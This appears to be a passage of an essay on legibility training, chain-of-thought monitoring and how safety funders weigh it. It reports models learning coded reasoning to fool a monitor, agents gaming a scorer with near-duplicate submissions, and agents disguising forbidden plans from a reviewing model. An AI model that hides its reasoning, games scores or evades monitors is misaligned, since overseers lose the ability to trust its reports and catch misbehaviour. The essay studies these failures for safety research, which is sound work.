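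Adding the mutual-information reward reduced this problem, even when the researchers also rewarded the model for evading a monitor. On coding and maths, the monitor was about as accurate as when they used true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict. Any protection therefore comes from rewarding a close link between reasoning and output, not from leaving the monitor out of training.

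The reward doesn't by itself prevent private codes, because the model scores its own reasoning and can understand a code that nobody else can. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small Qwen model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. In five runs with the mutual-information reward:

- one run produced heavily coded reasoning, with the highest mutual information of all but poor accuracy on the equations
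- three partly hid their reasoning
- one gave up trying to fool the monitor

These runs did not include the drift limit, which Bakker and Anwar added later. The limit discourages the model from developing a new code, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. They also checked whether training had made their compressed model better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. After adjusting for length, the uncompressed model complied 3.2% of the time. The compressed model complied 6.1% of the time before recovery training and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on the drift limit. Recovery training therefore added little control but did not remove what the compressed model had gained.

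Labels and a monitor did play a small part in the coding experiment. Bakker and Anwar tried four drift limits and chose one by measuring how many cheats a monitor caught during training and how many false alarms it raised. Choosing among four limits applies very little selection pressure. A developer who chose among many training runs this way would apply more, and would need to test the final model with a monitor and labels it hadn't used to make the choice.

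### Predictable behaviour and hidden motives

Reasoning can make an output fully predictable and still omit the motive. A support agent that writes only "I will answer no" has revealed what it will do, but not whether it is lying, mistaken or following an instruction. Naming a motive earns more reward only if it makes the output easier to predict, so a model that would act the same way for several reasons gains nothing by stating which one applies.

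Anwar and colleagues' theory has the same limit. It covers properties that an observer could judge from the prompt and output, such as whether a program cheats. They say it is unclear whether the theory applies to properties of the model or its computation, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. An overseer would need that information to detect a model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched.

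The support experiment is some evidence that relevant background can appear anyway. Its monitor counted reasoning as deceptive only if it showed that the model knew of the defect and planned to deny it. A plan to answer "no" wouldn't have been enough on its own, yet the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials after training. The reasoning therefore usually included the model's knowledge of the defect, though not necessarily its reason for misleading the customer.

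### How it differs from the prover–verifier game

Both methods try to make a model's text more useful to an overseer, but they reward different things.

| | OpenAI's 2024 game | Mutual-information training |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | Convincing, correct solutions in the helpful role | Reasoning that predicts the model's own output |
| Text it trains | The worked solution | The private chain of thought |
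| Who scores the text | A much weaker model | The model itself |
| Intended reader | A person checking the answer | A monitor watching for misbehaviour |
| Known answers needed | Yes | No |
| Practice against deception | A sneaky prover | None |

The two methods differ most in how they treat correctness. The 2024 game penalised a model in the helpful role for wrong solutions, while mutual-information training rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if the reasoning clearly leads to it. This training can therefore help an overseer notice a plan to cheat, but it may not help anyone find a mistake in a proof.

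Using the model as its own reader also removes the pressure to write small, plain steps. In Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, reasoning from a model rewarded only for passing the visible tests scored a perfect 4 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage. The reasoning was readable but left out information, which the method is designed to restore. Adding the monitor and mutual-information rewards raised coverage to 2.6.

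Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating mutual information using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that a code the other model couldn't read would earn no reward. This would bring the method closer to the 2024 game and to the training with a monitor that it was meant to avoid. But the risk would be smaller than with a penalty, because the other model would predict the output rather than judge whether the reasoning looked innocent. A harmless-looking plan followed by a cheat would therefore still lower the reward.

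### OpenAI's search and other proposals

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it was investigating "training schemes which encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation". It was also studying whether it could reverse the model's greater control over its reasoning, and looking at alternatives such as monitoring internal activity. OpenAI didn't name a training method in the statement or commit to using one.

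Bakker, Anwar and Louizos worked at Qualcomm AI Research, part of a chip company, so their work is evidence of industry interest but not of what frontier developers do. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, other researchers propose teaching a model to stop its internal computation early on words that are easy to predict. They expect the model, with less room to reason silently, to write down more of its reasoning.

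*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more broadly for greater openness to training on imperfect signals of good behaviour, but accepts that such training also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Bakker and Anwar are more cautious about using monitors directly. They cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal doesn't show a model how to change its reasoning.

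Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes improves monitorability, but not reliably. Xiong and colleagues found that very hard training tasks brought negligible gains, and that allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce the gains even when it improved performance. Frontier developers train on hard tasks with long reasoning, so they may benefit least from this side effect and therefore most need an objective that trains for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar have yet to test their objective on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or to check whether its gains survive further training.

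## Why researchers disagree over how much effort legibility training deserves

Researchers rarely argue in print about how much money or staff legibility training should get. Their views appear mainly in what they fund and work on, and little of that is legibility training. Supporters think oversight often fails because reviewers can't follow the work they are checking. Sceptics blame causes that clearer writing wouldn't remove, such as a reviewer's mistaken assumptions or a model's hidden aims. There is little evidence on how common each cause is. The most direct evidence comes from disagreements over AI-written research proposals, where misreadings and confusing text explained less than a quarter of cases.

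### Where the effort goes

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, is the broadest count of work in the field. It sorts about 800 links by research agenda but has no heading for legibility training or prover–verifier games. The table compares the two closest agendas with some of the larger ones.

| Agenda | Aim | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret | 44 |
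| Control | Get useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert safeguards | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Find misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning | 17 |
| Debate | Get reliable answers from models that argue against each other | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision | 4 |

The online version of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time people work on weak-to-strong generalisation. It puts the figure for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, at more than 500, mostly in companies' post-training teams. That category would probably include a developer's readability rewards. The survey therefore shows that legibility training is rare as a named public agenda, but it could still be common inside companies.

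The counts are too rough for the difference between four outputs and six to mean much, but the difference between six and 44 is probably real. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and concede that they mostly captured problems that someone can already write a paper about. One commenter found that all three titles listed in one section appeared to be invented.

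Public funders have put more money into related work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that includes Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In its first round, the fund gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million available to each, according to UK AISI. Many of the questions in its research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight. The agenda warns against treating this emphasis as a ranking, because it largely reflects what the institute's own teams and collaborators had worked on. The £27 million total doesn't show how much went to making outputs easier to check.

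In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems. The section on scalable oversight deals with grading signals that are noisy, expensive or wrong in ways a model can exploit. The researchers compare a model that exploits these signals to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly, even when the student knows they are flawed. Their suggestions include using AI assistance to build a better grading signal, training on easy questions in the hope that the lessons carry over to hard ones, and looking inside the model for signs that it believes its own answer.

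Those approaches improve the grader or work around it, while legibility training changes the work being graded. The two are sometimes alternative solutions to the same problem. For example, the Anthropic researchers worry that a strong model could write code too obscure for a weak monitor to check. They suggest monitoring the strong model's internal activity, which would be harder for it to control. Legibility training would instead try to make the code clearer.

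A third option is to preserve chain-of-thought monitorability, which OpenAI calls a core goal of its research programme. That goal is a reason to avoid training the reasoning text.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes AI agents that do alignment research themselves. Its five authors include Kirchner and Leike, who both worked on the 2024 experiment. They write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Under that constraint, a researcher can think legibility training is worthwhile and still leave it for later.

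### The case for more effort

Supporters of legibility training can point to the amount of AI-written work that people will have to check. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them.

The research group Arcadia Impact describes its own runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred results. The agents' language always drifts until outsiders can't follow it. For example, one agent wrote that its result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

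Arcadia's researchers judged these runs both too favorably and too harshly. One who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but missed an agent that had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the scoring. Another dismissed a whole run that contained some real research. Clearer writing might have prevented some of these errors, but Arcadia also blames the volume of output, and expects oversight to stay very hard even if the agents' reasoning is legible.

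The main reason to think training could help is that the gains in the 2024 experiment carried over from a small model to people. Kirchner and colleagues chose small models as verifiers partly because this scales better than relying on people alone. A developer could repeat the training for each new model without hiring more reviewers. The researchers call the game a promising candidate for scalable oversight.

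Another argument for more effort is that few groups work on legibility training, so one more experiment can teach the field a lot. The missing human tests needn't be expensive. OpenAI's main study collected 15,983 judgements of up to 45 seconds each, or at most about 200 hours of judging. Harder material would need experts, but at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers, a thousand ten-minute judgements would cost about $25,000, a small fraction of the Alignment Project's largest possible grant. Training the models would cost extra.

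However, neglect isn't evidence that a method works. Other researchers may have looked at the 2024 result and reasonably preferred another approach. The argument from neglect is stronger for a few decisive experiments than for a large permanent programme.

### Problems without known answers

The usual objection to legibility training is that it needs questions with known answers. Supporters can reply that only the training needs them, and that the clarity a model learns might carry over to open questions, as Kirchner and colleagues hoped. Anthropic's interest in training on easy questions rests on a similar hope.

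The objection is much weaker if clarity does carry over. Otherwise, a developer would accept the legibility tax in exchange for clearer solutions to problems that a program could already grade.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated alignment research could convince developers that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because when people can't supervise a task well, the results will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. In the online version, they add that uncertainties about different results will be correlated, because the agents share weights, training and data, and the human researchers share biases.

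Correlated errors matter because a safety assessment combines many results. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. A reader could understand every study and still miss this, because the problem lies in how the studies are related.

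Shared blind spots could also weaken legibility training itself. A small verifier trained on much the same data as the prover may accept the same bad argument, and training the prover against that verifier would then not make the argument's flaws easier for anyone to spot. Testing with human readers or another developer's verifiers would help reveal this problem.

### Text that persuades without being true

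A second objection is that clear text can make a wrong answer more convincing. The sneaky prover was trained to do this, but agents also try it without such training. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its proposals. One agent reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

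This is a strong objection to rewarding text for seeming clear. It is weaker against the 2024 game, which penalised convincing mistakes. OpenAI's contractors also judged a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so they couldn't have become more accurate just by accepting more of them. But beyond OpenAI's small pilot, supporters have little evidence on how well people resist a prover trained to fool them.

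### Commercial reasons to write clearly

Developers also have a commercial reason to improve readability, because customers prefer answers they can read. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, for example, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If companies will improve readability anyway, governments and charities might do more good by funding work that companies have less reason to do.

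Customers notice awkward prose at once but may never find a subtle error, so their complaints, like ordinary preference training, put more pressure on style than on checkability. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If he is right, commercial training can reward the appearance of good work. Commercial pressure is also weak for text that no customer reads, such as messages between research agents, although developers have their own reasons to want that research to be sound.

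This objection is persuasive about fluent, well-organised answers, but it is no reason to expect companies to pay for tests in which weaker readers look for planted mistakes, or to accept lower accuracy for better results on those tests.

### Machine-checked proofs as a substitute

Machine-checked proofs, which accompanied many of the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, are the best argument for putting less effort into legibility, at least in mathematics. Style and confidence have no effect on the program that checks a Lean proof, so a prover can't use persuasive writing to get a proof with a gap accepted. The program is about as close as anyone has come to building the sound verifier described in the prover–verifier game.

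A model can then write its proof in whatever form is easiest for it to produce. If the only question is whether the theorem is true, there is no reason to give up accuracy for readability. A translator can write a readable version afterwards, and any mistake in that version doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

People still have to read the statement being proved. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, and anyone can check them. But a full specification for a bank's software might run to hundreds of pages, and people would then have trouble reading the specification instead of the program.

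A reader's comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required, even though engineers had used formal verification among other safeguards. According to the commenter, it took human-factors researchers from outside the field to see that pilots were misunderstanding what the automation was doing. The comment cites no particular accident, but its general point is sound, because a proof can't show that someone chose the right property to prove.

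Nobody can write a formal specification for much of AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of detecting whether a model is deceptive, which requires correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to it. Formal proof can therefore replace legibility almost completely for a theorem and partly for a program, but it offers little help with judging whether a safety plan is wise.

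### Correct work from a model with bad aims

Some sceptics care more about why a model gave an answer than whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility in a way that ignores how the prover reasoned, so even complete success would reveal little about a model's aims. One question on Anthropic's list is whether models arrive at harmless-looking outputs "for the right reason". The list describes a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Clear, correct answers there wouldn't show how such a model would behave elsewhere.

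In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating automated research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. Legibility training mostly helps with evaluating the output, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why that may not be enough. They found the disguised plans by having a model read the agents' full records, including their chains of thought. A well-written description of the same method would have hidden the plans from anyone who read only the output.

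The reply comes from control research, which tries to make a model safe to use even if its aims are bad. A hostile model can do less damage if reviewers can check all its work before anyone relies on it. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a superhuman AI that writes very efficient sorting code that people can't easily read. Nobody could be confident that the code only sorted, whereas readable code has fewer places to hide an unwanted function.

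Legibility training works best for self-contained products, such as a proof or a short program. An agent that takes hundreds of actions over several days may do damage along the way and still hand over a flawless result. A researcher who worries mainly about such agents has good reason to fund monitoring first.

### What AI-written research suggests

Automated research is a useful test of these arguments because some of it can be scored objectively and some depends on judgement. Chen and colleagues worked on tasks with objective scores. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief). The best methods reduced all ten and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

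The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's earlier *Automated alignment researchers* gave similar grounds for optimism. Nine agents worked on training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weakly supervised model and one trained on correct labels.

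In both cases, progress depended on a score rather than on a person's ability to follow the work. Chen and colleagues still wanted people to understand the work, but they got readable documents without any legibility training. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, motivation and data. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results.

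Kirchner helped to design this system, which makes it an awkward example for supporters of legibility training. A rule and a reviewer may provide some of the same benefit with fewer resources and no legibility tax on the model. But the reviewing model was as strong as the agents, and a person may still struggle to follow a paper that contains every necessary detail. The methods also became more complex over each run, and Chen and colleagues found little sign that complexity itself raised the scores. A reward for simpler methods might therefore have made the work easier to check without lowering the scores much.

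TASTE covers research that has no objective score. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers rate AI-written proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the August 2026 study, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing.

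Clearer writing probably wouldn't close much of that gap, because the models and the people read the same proposals. The models' mistakes had other causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs written for different prompts.

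Writing played a larger part in the disagreements among people. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons they disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
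| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Even perfect writing could have prevented only the 23% of disagreements caused by misreadings and confusion. Differences in expectations and priorities account for 44%, and a clear proposal might make those differences easier to see without resolving them.

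The 23% may be too low for ordinary AI output, because the proposals were only 200 to 250 words long and a model had picked each one from ten versions, partly for clear communication. Arcadia's logs would surely have caused more confusion. But haste may have raised the figure. Each researcher had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

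*IdeaTaste* (2026) also suggests that presentation is not the main weakness of AI-written research. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals in four research areas with work that human researchers later published. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing who wrote what, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A developer that wanted better research ideas would therefore gain little from training a model to express its current ones more clearly. But presenting weak ideas clearly makes careful checking more important.

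### How one belief changes a budget

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the share of failures that unreadable work causes. Two researchers have £10 million to spend on preventing 1,000 oversight failures, in which a reviewer approves work that should have been rejected. Ana thinks unreadable work causes 10% of the failures, and Ben thinks it causes 40%. They agree that only legibility training prevents those failures, that only other research prevents the rest, and that both kinds of spending have the same diminishing returns:

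share of failures prevented = 0.8 × √(spending ÷ £10 million)

If p is the share of failures caused by unreadable work, the split that prevents the most failures gives legibility training:

£10 million × p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Ana would therefore spend about £0.12 million on it and Ben about £3.08 million, a 25-fold difference that comes from a fourfold difference in one belief. The table shows how many failures each budget would prevent, and how many a compromise of £1 million would prevent.

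| True share caused by unreadable work | Ana's £0.12 million | Compromise of £1 million | Ben's £3.08 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 | 708 | 643 |
| 40% | 512 | 557 | 577 |

If Ana sets the budget and Ben is right, 65 more failures get through than necessary, compared with 81 if Ben sets it and Ana is right. The compromise lets through only 16 or 20 more than necessary, depending on who is right. Because returns diminish this quickly, a modest programme is a sensible choice for a funder who doesn't know which of them is right.

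The result also depends on how well legibility training works. If Ben came to think it was only half as effective as the other research, his budget would fall to £1 million. Real failures are also harder to separate by cause, since a reviewer may miss an error both because the text is confusing and because they share the author's mistaken assumption.

### Disagreements about facts and about priors

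Ana and Ben disagree about a fact, and they could test it by planting mistakes in AI-written work and comparing how many mistakes reviewers catch in the original text and in a clearer version. TASTE's sorted discussions are a first step, but they explain disagreements about which proposal is better, not why reviewers miss mistakes.

Two other disputes are factual. One is whether legibility carries over to questions without an answer key. Researchers could test this by training a model on easy problems, having experts grade its work on hard ones, and checking whether weaker readers reach the same verdicts. The other is whether commercial pressure already makes answers checkable. Researchers could give weaker readers correct and incorrect answers from successive products and measure whether the readers tell them apart better with each new product.

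No one can yet test whether people will be able to check the work of AI systems far more capable than they are, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller gaps in ability. Someone who expects the 2024 result to hold as the gap widens will value legibility training more than someone who expects clear explanations to stop helping at some point, even if both accept every published result. Researchers may also disagree about how long people will do the checking. If AI systems take over most of it within a few years, readability for people will matter less, although a weak but trusted model might still need work that it can follow.

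Beliefs about whether models have hidden aims are even harder to test, because a model that conceals its aims well would look much like one that has none. A researcher who thinks models are likely to conceal their aims will favour monitoring and interpretability, even if legibility training works as well as its supporters hope.

Values matter too. Ana and Ben counted every failure equally, but many safety researchers care most about a small number of catastrophes. If Ben thought the failures that legibility training can't prevent were three times as harmful on average, he would cut its budget from £3.08 million to £0.47 million without changing his mind about any of the evidence.
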